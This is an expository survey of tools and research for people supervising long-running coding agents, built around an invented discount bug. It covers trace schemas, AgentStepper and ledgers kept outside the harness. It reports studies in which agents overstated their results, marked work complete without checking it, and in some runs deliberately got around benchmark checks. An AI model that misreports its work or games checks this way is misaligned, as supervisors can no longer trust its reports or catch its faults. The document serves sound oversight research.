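# Execution-trace tools for people supervising long-running coding agents

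## What a coding agent's run leaves behind and what its supervisor must decide

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing and carrying out actions, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent later returns changed code and a short written report. It may take three actions or several hundred, and work for less than a minute or more than a day. The software around the agent logs each action. The supervisor, the person responsible for the work, can read this log, but hardly anyone could read all of it for a long run. Execution-trace tools are programs that record, condense, search or rerun such histories. Most of them originated in the older field of debugging ordinary programs.

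### The loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It cannot open a file. The harness makes it an agent: ordinary software that sends the model its prompts, executes the actions it asks for and returns the results. (Many researchers say "scaffold"; Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, say "agent program".)

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of the tools the model may use. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message instead.

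A step is one action and its result, and a run is all the steps from the request to the final report. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, add the model's stated reasoning to each step and call the resulting series of thought, action and result triples a trajectory. Others, such as *SERA* (2026), use "trajectory" only for the record of a run and call the run itself a rollout.

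The Codex harness resends the whole history with every request, so a statistic about run length could refer to the length of the final record or to the much larger total sent. Both are measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the harness has sent 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about five million. When the history approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far.

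### Three steps and what they leave

Take an invented but ordinary case. An online shop gives customers 10% off unless their account specifies another discount. A developer tells the agent that customers with a discount of zero are still getting 10% off, and asks for a fix. The agent starts by searching the code. In a simplified version of Codex's format, with the output cut to the lines that matter, the step looks like this:

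```
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_01", "name": "shell",
 "arguments": "{\"command\": \"grep -rn discount shop/\"}"}
{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_01",
 "output": "shop/customers.py:31: discount = row['discount'] or None
            shop/pricing.py:12:   rate = discount or 0.10"}
```

Line 12 of `pricing.py` looks guilty. In Python, `discount or 0.10` gives 0.10 whenever `discount` is zero or missing. The agent rewrites the line so that only a missing discount triggers the default:

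```
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_02", "name": "shell",
 "arguments": "{\"command\": \"sed -i 's/discount or 0.10/0.10 if
   discount is None else discount/' shop/pricing.py\"}"}
{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_02", "output": ""}
```

The output is empty because this editing command prints nothing when it works. The most important event of the run has left a blank string, and a reader has to work out the change from the command. Then come the tests:

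```
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_03", "name": "shell",
 "arguments": "{\"command\": \"pytest -q tests/test_pricing.py\"}"}
{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_03",
 "output": "14 passed in 0.31s"}
```

The agent ends with a message that customers with a zero discount now pay full price and that all tests pass. Before a call, Codex may also store a reasoning record with a readable summary and an encrypted part that the supervisor cannot read.

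The message is wrong. The next customer with a zero discount who buys something for 80 dollars pays 72. If a developer records the shop's own code while it handles that order, the reason is plain:

```
load_customer(id=7)
    row['discount'] = 0
    discount = None
total(price=80.00, discount=None)
    rate = 0.10
    return 72.00
```

Line 31 of `customers.py` turns the zero into "missing" before the pricing code receives it. The fix was correct but incomplete, and the fourteen tests passed because they call the pricing function directly without loading a customer.

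### Two records with one name

People use "execution trace" for two kinds of record. An agent trace records the steps of a run, including messages, commands, results and file changes. A program trace records the calls a program made, the lines it ran and the values it assigned as it executed.

A supervisor needs the agent trace to find out what the agent looked at before editing, or whether it ran the tests after its last change. The agent trace is also needed to check whether a command deleted data or read a file of passwords, because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out, such effects may never appear in the resulting code. Questions about the program's behaviour, such as which lines the tests exercised, what value a variable held, or where a wrong number came from, need the program trace. In the shop example, the agent's closing message made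 one claim of each kind. The agent trace is enough to check that the tests in that one file passed, but checking that customers now pay full price requires running the shop's code.

The agent trace does contain some information about program behaviour, because agents run programs and the harness logs whatever those programs print. Here, the output of the first search included the clue, line 31, but a supervisor would recognise it as a clue only after learning the answer.

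One can also attach an ordinary debugger to the harness, since it is itself a program. Hutter and Pradel note that this exposes details such as how the harness contacts a remote model, but little about the course of the agent's work.

### How much there is to read

Run length depends heavily on the agent. In 2025 Bouzenia and Pradel examined 40 runs from each of three bug-fixing agents. Runs averaged 23,000 tokens for AutoCodeRover, 220,000 for RepairAgent and 1.2 million for OpenHands. RepairAgent and OpenHands took similar numbers of steps, 34 and 29, so most of the gap between them comes from how much text each harness sent per step. These counts include repeated text each time the harness sent it.

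Those counts are for agent versions from mid-2025 or earlier, and the 2026 figures cover a wider range. Benchmark tasks that ask for a single bug fix still produce runs of moderate size. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports median run lengths on SWE-Bench, a collection of real GitHub issues, of 39 to 42 rounds of model call and action for a smaller model and 70 to 74 for a larger one. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median of 36,000 tokens per run.

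*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is at the other end of the range. It gave agents 20 large jobs, such as writing a C compiler in Rust, with time limits of two to ten hours. Across 1,300 runs, median token use was 7.6 million, the mean was 27.2 million and the maximum was 877.4 million. Token use again depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in one harness and 4.8 million in another.

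Nearly all of the 27 million tokens are repeated history, so nobody would have to read them all. The models wrote about 0.5% of them, which still averages nearly 150,000 tokens per run. At the usual rough rate of three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 110,000 words, the length of a full-length novel, not counting the output of the commands. Some of what the models wrote may be reasoning that the supervisor never sees, and a good deal of it is repetition. One run contained 877 identical tool calls in a row.

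Runs in everyday use are usually shorter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges between person and agent. Each prompt led to an average of about ten actions, occasionally more than a hundred, and about 2,400 words of output. In another analysis, Anthropic measured how long the agent worked before returning control. The median was about 45 seconds, The Decoder reported. The 99.9th percentile, which only one exchange in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

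So, at least up to last spring, a person could read most interactive runs in full. But the session data leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which probably includes most of the long unattended runs.

The number of runs adds to the supervisor's work. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, found that 90% used coding agents at work weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 59% used agents at work at any frequency in April, up from 31% a year before. The two surveys reached different people and asked different questions, and the later date of the JetBrains survey can explain only part of the gap. Code repositories also show a rise in use. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues,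 2026) looked for signs of agent use, such as agent configuration files and commits credited to an agent. It found them in 72% to 76% of recently created projects and in 26% to 33% of older ones, though many of the new projects are themselves AI tools.

Few figures are available on people who run several agents at once. In the Stack Overflow survey, 85% of those with several specialised agents used agents daily, as did 77% of those with overlapping or coordinated agents, compared with 54% of those with a single agent. The people with the most records to follow were therefore also the most frequent users, but these percentages don't show how many such people there are or how many runs each of them watches.

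### Four decisions

People who delegate to an agent mostly decide what it should do and let it decide how. Anthropic used a model to classify the decisions in its sessions, and attributed about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) to the person but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). A supervisor therefore knows roughly what the agent was supposed to build, but has to learn from the record how it did the work. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and list approving actions, intervening, and deciding whether to accept the code among the developers' tasks. If the result is bad, someone must also find out why.

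Approval comes before an action takes effect. The harness pauses, shows a proposed command and waits for a yes or no. The supervisor can read the steps so far and the proposed command but has no result yet, and the agent does no work until the supervisor answers.

Intervening means stopping or redirecting a running agent. The supervisor often gets no prompt to do this and has to notice that something is wrong, perhaps while three other agents are running. Some warning signs can be counted, such as repeated tool calls. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Code's success rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest stretch of identical consecutive tool calls in a run grew. Hard tasks may cause both the repetition and the failure, so this finding does not prove that stopping such a run early would have prevented the failure.

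When the agent reports that it is done, the supervisor accepts the result or sends it back. The report is weak evidence that the work is complete. In *SWE-Marathon*, each of the 13 combinations of model and harness completed fewer than 30% of its attempts. In 524 of the 526 failures that Desai and colleagues could attribute to the agent, a model reading the traces found signs that the agent had not checked its work adequately. These tasks were exceptionally hard, and a routine bug fix should be more likely to succeed. But in 10.2% of all runs, the agent submitted work containing a deliberate way around the benchmark's checks, which is a reason to look beyond passing tests. Developers seem to know that their confidence depends on checking. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the most common answer about trust in AI output, at 48%, was that they trust it when they can easily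 verify it.

Investigating a failure is usually the least hurried of the four decisions and the one that needs the most detail. The fault may lie in the request, a choice by the model, the harness, the machine the agent ran on, or old code it never touched. Of 746 failed runs that Desai and colleagues examined, 141 broke down before the agent did anything. Another 79 left too little evidence for a confident diagnosis, even with the full trace.

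### Tools made for ordinary programs

Three kinds of debugging tools are relevant to these decisions. Visualization draws an execution as a picture, such as a timeline or call graph, so a reader can see its overall shape before going into detail. Record-replay debugging saves enough about an execution to reconstruct it later, so a reader can go back to a moment before the fault. Slicing keeps the parts of a program or trace that could have affected a chosen value and hides the rest. In the shop example, a slice starting from the 72.00 would include line 31.

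Most of the evidence that such tools help comes from people debugging ordinary programs. Applying it to agent runs is an inference, which Hutter and Pradel call a hypothesis. They argue that both jobs involve following a sequence of events, inspecting the state at chosen moments and changing something to see what happens. In their test, twelve participants read an agent trace and then looked for bugs in harnesses, which is work for people who build agents more than for people who supervise them. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, tested something closer to a supervisor's work by timing how quickly people could find facts in a trace, but they had only eight participants.

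There is also a real reason for doubt. An ordinary program computes each value from earlier ones by rules that a tool can follow backwards, for example from 72.00 to `rate` to the missing discount. A model's next action depends on its entire prompt and may differ if the harness sends that prompt again. Line 31 explains the lost zero, but no line in the agent trace explains in the same way why the agent passed over `customers.py`.

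The inference takes far fewer steps for program traces. The code an agent delivers is an ordinary program, and debugging tools work on it as they do on any other. The difference is that the reader did not write the code and may never have seen it.

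## How programmers come to understand code they did not write

Since at least the 1980s, researchers have watched programmers work with unfamiliar programs to learn how they come to understand them. Nearly all of these studies are about source code, so they apply directly to a supervisor reading the code an agent delivered, but only by analogy to one reading the record of how the agent produced it.

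### The questions they ask

Sillito (2006), in *Asking and answering questions during a programming change task*, ran two studies of people changing programs. In one, newcomers to a medium-sized program worked on assigned changes, and in the other, professionals worked on their own changes to code they already knew. Sillito identified 44 types of question from these studies and grouped them into four categories, a catalogue also published with Murphy and De Volder. People ask where to start, what connects directly to a piece of code they have found, how several connected pieces work together, and how groups of pieces relate to one another.

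In the online shop from the previous section, a programmer might first ask where the code mentions discounts, and then what calls the pricing function. It is harder to work out how a customer's discount gets from the database into a price, and harder still to work out what else must change if the shop begins to treat a zero discount differently from a missing one. The agent's search found only where to start. The agent never followed the path from the database to the price, which is where the bug was.

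A supervisor doesn't quite fit either of Sillito's groups. Someone who has worked on the shop for years knows yesterday's code but is a newcomer to the agent's overnight changes.

LaToza and Myers (2010), in *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, asked 179 professional developers at Microsoft which hard questions about code they had recently asked. They sorted the replies into 94 distinct questions in 21 categories, and no single question dominated. The largest category, with 42 of about 370 reports, was rationale, including why someone wrote the code this way (14 reports), why they didn't write it another way (15), and whether a feature of it was "intentional, accidental, or a hack" (9). LaToza and Myers knew of no research that addressed these questions. Twelve developers reported asking "How did this runtime state occur?" Debuggers that record an execution and let people search it already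 existed for this question, but they did not cover every situation. The counts are based on what developers at one company recalled in a survey, so they don't measure how often each question comes up in a working day.

"Why" can also mean several things. Al Safwan and Servant (2019) interviewed 20 developers and surveyed another 24 about the reasons behind commits, the sets of changes that programmers save to a project's history. The developers broke the rationale for a commit into separate components. A supervisor who asks why the agent changed line 12 may want to know what it was trying to achieve, what else it considered, or what made the change look safe. A tool that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

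### Searching and reading

Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006), in *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*, gave developers an unfamiliar program and 70 minutes to work on two bugs and three enhancements. The developers switched between looking for relevant code, following its connections to other code, and gathering the pieces they expected to need. Their searches often failed because they had to rely on a few cues in the code or the running program, many of which were misleading. Many developers also kept relevant code in open tabs, then used the tabs for something else and had to find the code again. Moving around the code took about 35% of their time.

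An agent's closing message is a cue of this kind. In the shop, the message is about pricing and the changed file is `pricing.py`, so a supervisor checking the fix will probably start there, one file away from the remaining bug.

Before changing a program, a person can read all of it line by line, which researchers call systematic reading, or read only what the task seems to need. Nobody reads a large program systematically, so for large programs the useful comparison is between better and worse ways of choosing what to read. Robillard, Coelho and Murphy (2004), in *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code*, studied this by giving five developers the same task in jEdit, a text editor with about 65,000 lines of code. The developers had to add a setting to turn off automatic saving. They had an hour to read and two hours to make the change, which took about 65 lines across six files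 when one of the researchers did it.

Two of the five developers produced good solutions, one produced an average solution, and two failed. The two who succeeded searched by keyword and followed cross-references from one piece of code to the next. They wrote down which parts they would change and then mostly kept to the plan. The two who failed scrolled and browsed more, kept returning to the same few places, and tried to fit the whole change into one of them. Both successful developers finished the editing in little more than half the time allowed, so the careful approach was not slower.

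One of the developers who failed scrolled to the method that mattered most for the task, paused with the word "Autosave" on the screen, and moved on without acting on it. Robillard and colleagues suggest that people notice relevant code only when they are looking for it. One recording is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it should worry anyone who plans to supervise agents by skimming their traces. A supervisor could scroll past line 31 in the shop agent's first search result just as easily.

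The way people read seems to matter less on a very small program. In *Individual Differences in Program Comprehension Strategies in Unfamiliar Programming Systems*, Ko and Uttl (2003) gave 75 undergraduates a short script with four bugs in an unfamiliar statistics package. After 20 minutes, 14 students had fixed none of the bugs and one had fixed all four. Ko and Uttl saw three distinct strategies, none of which produced the best results. Students tended to succeed when they knew something relevant to the particular bug. The script fitted on about one page, so they had little code to search through. Ko and Uttl also mention an earlier experiment whose participants seemed to read only as needed, partly because an unfamiliar code viewer frustrated them. A bad viewer may therefore lead supervisors to read in a way they would not otherwise choose.

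### Experts and their guesses

Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, recorded 16 programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane as they thought aloud over a faulty sales report program. One statement was missing, so the report repeated numbers that it should have printed once. Vessey did not decide in advance who was an expert. She sorted the programmers afterwards by how smoothly they had worked, counting how often they switched activity, went back to check the problem, or jumped to another part of the program. Smooth work, she argued, is a sign of chunking, the ability to take in a group of lines as one meaningful unit. (Weiser's finding that programmers remember slices suggests that such a unit need not consist of neighbouring lines.)

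The eight experts took 15 minutes 40 seconds on average, and the eight novices took 28 minutes 3 seconds. All five programmers who proposed a wrong repair were novices. Managers at the centre had also rated the programmers, mostly by length of service, but their ratings distinguished fast programmers from slow ones much less well than the expert and novice grouping did, and the fastest programmer had been working as one for two weeks.

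This is somewhat circular. A person who gets stuck will jump around more, so Vessey's method would class that person as a novice because of the difficulty the classification is supposed to explain. She asked for a repeat test on new data for a related reason. The recordings still provide useful evidence about guessing. Nine of the programmers stated 19 hypotheses, and only two were correct, both from the same expert. The experts' first guesses were no better than the novices', but the experts were less committed to their guesses and revised them to fit the program's structure. Four novices settled early on a wrong cause, and three of them missed signs that they were wrong.

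Another novice found the missing statement in under 14 minutes, then took 25 more to satisfy himself that it was the cause. He knew where the fault was but did not have a working understanding of how the program produced its output.

### Locations against hypotheses

Many debugging tools rank or highlight the lines most likely to contain a fault and leave the explanation to the programmer. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) tested whether these locations are the right thing to give programmers.

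They first watched recordings of three developers who streamed their work online. One developer could not get a face-detection program to compile and spent about 20 minutes trying explanations from the web, all of them wrong. Then two viewers suggested that the program was not linking to a library properly. A three-word search on that idea led to the fix.

For the experiment, 20 developers from a graduate course each worked on three small web programs, of 36 to 45 lines, that had defeated people on the question site Stack Overflow. Their industrial experience ranged from none to 20 years, with a median of two. Each task had three stages:

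- For seven minutes participants could run the program but not see its code.
- For ten minutes they could read the code and documentation but not run anything.
- For twenty minutes they could edit and run the program and try to fix it.

At every stage, the programmers wrote down what they thought was wrong. When the code appeared, they got either no help, two possible fault locations, or two possible hypotheses, with a different condition for each task. In each pair, the first item was wrong and the second was right, to imitate a good but imperfect tool. Each hypothesis came with a suggestion for testing it. For example, when a figure did not move across the page, the correct hypothesis was that the code set the new position wrongly, and the suggestion was to check that the value was right and in pixels.

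Without help, participants formed few hypotheses, with a median of two per defect, and most were wrong. Before seeing the code, they wrote 27 hypotheses, of which three were correct. By the end they had 38, of which 15 were correct. Across all 60 attempts, participants with a correct hypothesis by the end of the reading stage were about five times as likely to fix the defect as those without one. Still, in six of the 20 failed attempts, the participant had a correct hypothesis by then but could not turn it into working code.

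Participants fixed 11 of 20 defects with no help, 13 of 20 when given locations and 16 of 20 when given hypotheses. The locations did not lead more people to the correct explanation. At the end of the reading stage, 45% had it whether or not they were given locations. One participant said the marked lines gave her something to focus on but that she was "still not sure how to fix the code".

With hypotheses, success rose from 11 of 20 attempts (55%) to 16 of 20 (80%). Alaboudi and LaToza report that hypotheses made success six times as likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds of success rose from about 1.2 to 1 to 4 to 1, which gives a raw ratio of a little over three. Adjusting for experience, technical knowledge and the difficulty of each task raises the ratio to 6.24. The gain is substantial, but each condition had only 20 attempts, and the gap between hypotheses and locations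 is only three attempts.

Two features of the design also favoured hypotheses. First, knowing the location of a fault saves hardly any searching in a 40-line program. Alaboudi and LaToza accept that locations might help more in a larger one, though Parnin and Orso had found that ranked lists of suspect lines do not always help. Second, the correct hypotheses came from accepted Stack Overflow solutions, a better source than most tools have.

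A tool that marks suspicious steps in an agent trace therefore gives the supervisor only part of the help they need. The marks may save a lot of reading in a run of several hundred steps, though the experiment could not measure this. But if the tool highlights the shop agent's first search, the supervisor sees `row['discount'] or None`, which seems harmless to anyone who isn't already thinking about zeros. The tool would help more if it also gave a possible explanation, such as that something is turning zero into "missing" before the price calculation, and a test, such as loading a customer whose discount is 0 and printing the value. The test takes a minute, so the supervisor loses little time if the explanation is wrong.

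A tool that gives explanations could mislead people in a way that a plain highlight does not. Vessey's novices did badly because they would not abandon a wrong idea, and an official-looking label on step 212 could make a supervisor hold on to one too. Offering at least two possible explanations, each with a way to reject it, is closer to what Alaboudi and LaToza tested and probably safer than a single confident diagnosis. They did not try it on agent traces, where hypotheses about the agent's own choices are also harder to test.

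### When a model wrote the code

The older experiments mostly inferred that people understood code if they could fix a bug in it or change it. That inference fails when an agent does the work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes an online study in which some participants did a web development task with a coding agent and others used a chatbot that left them to write the code. Afterwards everyone answered questions about their own code and had to extend it without the agent. The agent improved productivity but harmed understanding. Among its users, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well, so Vessey's gap between experts and novices persisted but was no longer visible in the finished work.

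People seem to notice their weaker understanding of generated code more in general than in particular cases. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants rated their understanding of generated code only slightly below their understanding of their own code, and about half reported no difference. Yet in interviews, all 33 agreed that they generally understand generated code less well. Nine said that their grasp of it is usually weak and that it feels more like unknown code. These are self-ratings, and people are unlikely to report what they have missed. A supervisor who returns to a run after ten hours has presumably seen less of the code than someone who generated it in a short session.

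Coding agents write mostly simple code. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 5,027 Python files from 591 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by three agents. More than 90% of the language features in them were at a basic level and under 1% at the most advanced, much as in human pull requests. Working programmers should therefore have less trouble with individual statements than Ko and Uttl's students did. But simple statements can still combine to cause bugs, and both faulty lines in the shop used a plain `or`. Simplicity probably still helps, since the agent users in *(Im)Paired Programming* understood their code better when the agent had written simpler code.

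The absence of a human author matters most for questions about rationale, which were already the largest group of hard questions in 2010. A developer who wonders whether an odd line is deliberate can normally ask a colleague. Colleagues forget and make up reasons too, but they may remember a conversation or a constraint that nobody wrote down. A supervisor can ask the agent the same question and get a fluent answer, but the model generates that answer on the spot from whatever history the harness sends it. The answer may also be wrong about the code. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) shows that agents can struggle to understand code. It makes sense to treat the agent's explanation as one more hypothesis to test.

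Agents leave a list of what they looked at before each change, which human authors almost never do. In LaToza and Myers's survey, 13 reports concerned when, how, by whom and why someone had changed a piece of code. An agent's trace shows the first three and narrows down the possible reasons. In the shop example, it shows that the agent saw one line of `customers.py` in a search result and never opened the file.

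### Four needs

These studies support four requirements for a supervision tool. Only the third is close to something tested in a controlled experiment, and that experiment tested the effect of giving people hypotheses, not of making hypotheses quick to check.

- Start from a symptom. A supervisor usually begins with a wrong price, a failed test or a missing file, and needs a route from there to the code and steps that could have caused it without having to guess a good search term.
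- Move between overview and detail. Each edit should link to the request behind it, the code it affects and the tests that ran afterwards, with an easy way back, so that the supervisor can follow connections instead of scrolling.
- Test a hypothesis cheaply. Running one more command against the delivered code or a snapshot should take a minute and leave the agent's work untouched.
- Keep one's place. Bookmarks and notes should stay attached to particular steps and lines when the supervisor closes the viewer or turns to another agent.

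## Recording a run: what the agent says and what happened

All four needs depend on what some program saved while the agent was working. In the shop example, the harness saved the editing command but not the changed file. The command is enough to work out a single edit, but in a 300-step run where some steps failed and others ran scripts that rewrote other files, hardly anyone could work out what `pricing.py` contained at step 140.

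### What to save at each step

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes each event in a run by its action, execution state, output, time and resulting state. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) also saves the model's version and its sampling settings, which control how much its replies vary. The schema below combines these fields with a few others that a supervisor needs.

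| Field | Contents | What it helps a supervisor check |
|---|---|---|
| `run`, `step`, `agent`, `parent` | Position in the run, which agent acted, and which step started that agent | Who did the work and at whose request |
| `start`, `end` | Times | Whether the tests ran after the last edit |
| `model`, `environment` | Model version and settings, machine image, language version | Why two runs of the same task differ |
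| `prompt` | Pointer to the exact text sent to the model | What the model had in front of it |
| `message` | What the model wrote | The stated reason for the action |
| `action` | Tool and full arguments | What the agent asked for |
| `status` | Proposed, acknowledged, rejected or timed out | Whether the harness reported success |
| `result` | Output and exit code (zero normally means success) | What the agent learned from the step |
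| `files` | Snapshots before and after, and the difference | What changed on disk |

In this form, the second step of the shop run looks like this, with invented names and times:

```
{"run": "shop-17", "step": 2, "agent": "main", "parent": null,
 "start": "02:14:07.310", "end": "02:14:07.352",
 "model": {"version": "model-x-2026-11", "temperature": 1.0},
 "environment": {"image": "shop-dev:5c1e", "python": "3.13"},
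 "prompt": "sha256:88d0...",
 "message": "Zero counts as missing here. I'll fix line 12.",
 "action": {"tool": "shell", "command": "sed -i 's/discount or
   0.10/0.10 if discount is None else discount/' shop/pricing.py"},
 "status": "acknowledged",
 "result": {"exit_code": 0, "output": ""},
 "files": {"before": "a41f9c2", "after": "d07be35",
   "diff": ["shop/pricing.py, line 12",
     "- rate = discount or 0.10",
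     "+ rate = 0.10 if discount is None else discount"]}}
```

The `status` field separates requested actions from completed ones. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions and found that 40 of the 3,548 requested file changes (1.1%) never succeeded. A viewer that displays a change as soon as the agent requests it would show all 40 as done.

The `parent` field matters when an agent hands part of its job to a sub-agent, a second agent that works from its own prompt and sends back a short summary. If the harness saves only the summary, the supervisor can't check it against the steps the sub-agent took.

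This schema is enough for reading a run. Re-executing one exactly takes more, as the section on replay explains.

### Who wrote the record

Some fields in this record deserve more trust than others. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of agent records into three grades of evidence, based on who wrote them. The weakest is narration, which is the agent's own words, including its closing report. The harness log is stronger and holds the commands and results as the harness recorded them. The strongest is outside observation, which comes from a program that the harness does not control, such as a version-control tool that compares the files on disk or an operating system that lists every process it starts.

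In the shop record, `message` is the agent's narration, while `action`, `status` and `result` are part of the harness log. The `files` field counts as outside observation only if a separate program takes the snapshots.

Dai and colleagues found that language models are poor at distinguishing these grades. They gave three models the records of short runs and asked each to name the fault and quote the evidence. The models named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, but only 69%, 41% and 48% of their quotations came from anything other than narration. All three models overestimated that share, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A trace viewer should therefore use a fixed rule to label each passage by the program that wrote it, rather than ask a model to judge.

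### When the report and the log disagree

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the steps that came before them. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what the log supported. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate inside companies may differ.

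Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had then admitted the problem. Often the agent had done real work and drawn too much from it:

- One agent kept only the summary line of a code checker's output, which gave the number of files checked and recorded no fixes. It then told the user "All clean". The line shows that the check ran, not that it found no errors, and a later check found one.
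- Another passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done". It had pushed them to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed.
- A third reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version.

Sorting these cases out took a median of three further messages from the user.

Agents also tend to mark work as finished before checking it. Khan and K S found 322 to-do items that agents had marked complete after editing code. For 186 of them (58%), the log contained no test or other check between those two steps. Some of those items were probably finished anyway. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but it had never run the exact version it delivered.

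Outright cover-ups seem to be much rarer than overstatement. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small tasks, each with a shortcut that made the job look finished. In 12 runs, most of the 14 combinations of model and harness never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. This fault is much narrower than the ones Yang and colleagues counted, so the two results are compatible.

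A program can do much of this comparison. Yang and colleagues gave a model each report, the log and a list of typical discrepancies. The model caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. However, it had to treat the log as true.

### AgentStepper, and an edit that never happened

The harness log can be wrong too. The clearest case comes from Hutter and Pradel, who built AgentStepper, a debugger for coding agents. Developers connect it by adding calls to the harness before and after each model query and tool call. Hutter and Pradel connected it to SWE-agent, RepairAgent and ExecutionAgent, which each needed five to seven calls and 39 to 42 changed lines. So few changes are needed because a harness usually sends all its queries and tool calls through a few central functions.

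AgentStepper then shows the run as two parallel conversations, one between the harness and the model and the other between the harness and its tools. A language model condenses each message into one sentence. Because successive prompts repeat much of the same text, the summarizing model also gets the preceding message and an instruction to describe only what is new. Clicking a summary opens the full text. AgentStepper can also pause a live run and let a person edit it, which a later section covers.

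After every tool call, AgentStepper commits the project's files to a separate git branch. SWE-agent works on a copy of the project inside a sealed container and normally releases its changes only when it submits a solution, so Hutter and Pradel had to export the changes after each tool call. RepairAgent writes a proposed fix, tests it and may remove it if the tests fail. Hutter and Pradel added a commit between the writing and the removal because the failed attempt might otherwise have left no trace in the history.

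In the RepairAgent case, the agent was trying to fix a bug in a Java library. A fault in the harness kept its edits from reaching the code, but the editing tool still returned a success message. An agent that reads this message could reasonably report that it made the change, and the `status` field in the schema above would read "acknowledged". Git compares the files themselves, so the snapshots showed that nothing had changed.

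Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper with twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates. Six used AgentStepper, and the other six read the raw logs in a code editor. All worked with preloaded, finished runs. They first had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which SWE-agent got stuck repeating an edit. They then had 12 minutes for each of two harness bugs, the RepairAgent fault and one that stopped ExecutionAgent from connecting to its container.

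| | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension score | 64% | 67% |
| Harness bugs found | 2 of 12 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Frustration, on a seven-point scale | 5.4 | 2.4 |

(Hutter and Pradel call the comprehension scores means in one place and medians in another. They left out two bug-finding attempts by a participant who already knew both agents.)

Three of five people found the RepairAgent bug with AgentStepper, compared with one of six without it. The snapshots probably helped. But the results were the same for the ExecutionAgent bug, which had nothing to do with file changes, so the study cannot separate the effect of the snapshots from that of the summaries or the layout. The groups were also very small, and a later section rechecks the statistics.

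The comprehension result is more worrying for supervisors because the task is closer to their work. AgentStepper users scored only three points higher but rated their own performance on it significantly better, so a pleasant viewer may make people more confident without making them much better informed.

One-sentence summaries also add another account of the run, written by a model that can misread the log. Yan and colleagues interviewed twelve regular users of coding agents, who distrusted agent-written summaries and preferred to see observable actions. A summary is still useful for finding a step, as long as the full record is one click away.

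### Observers outside the harness

AgentStepper takes its snapshots when the harness calls it, so it can miss whatever the harness leaves out. Dai and colleagues found such omissions, without looking for them, in the SWE-agent harness, which accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar fault, 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one model had records that looked orderly but were incomplete. Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

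Dai and colleagues noticed the missing calls because their test setup kept a second log, or ledger, outside the harness. It copied all traffic to and from the model and listed every process started and every file changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission by the harness and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a rewrite. On runs for which they had fixed the rules beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarm about added or changed text in 84 untouched records. In an earlier set of records, human readers working without the ledger flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones.

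Traces needed to include process records as well as model traffic. In one experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it, so the copied traffic also contained the false result. The test process's exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where it happened.

Operating-system events also show what happens inside a command. A harness logs that the agent ran a script, but *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that the harness's trace may not show what generated scripts, compiled programs and their child processes do. If `cleanup.py` deletes a folder and prints nothing, the harness log contains only the command and its empty output.

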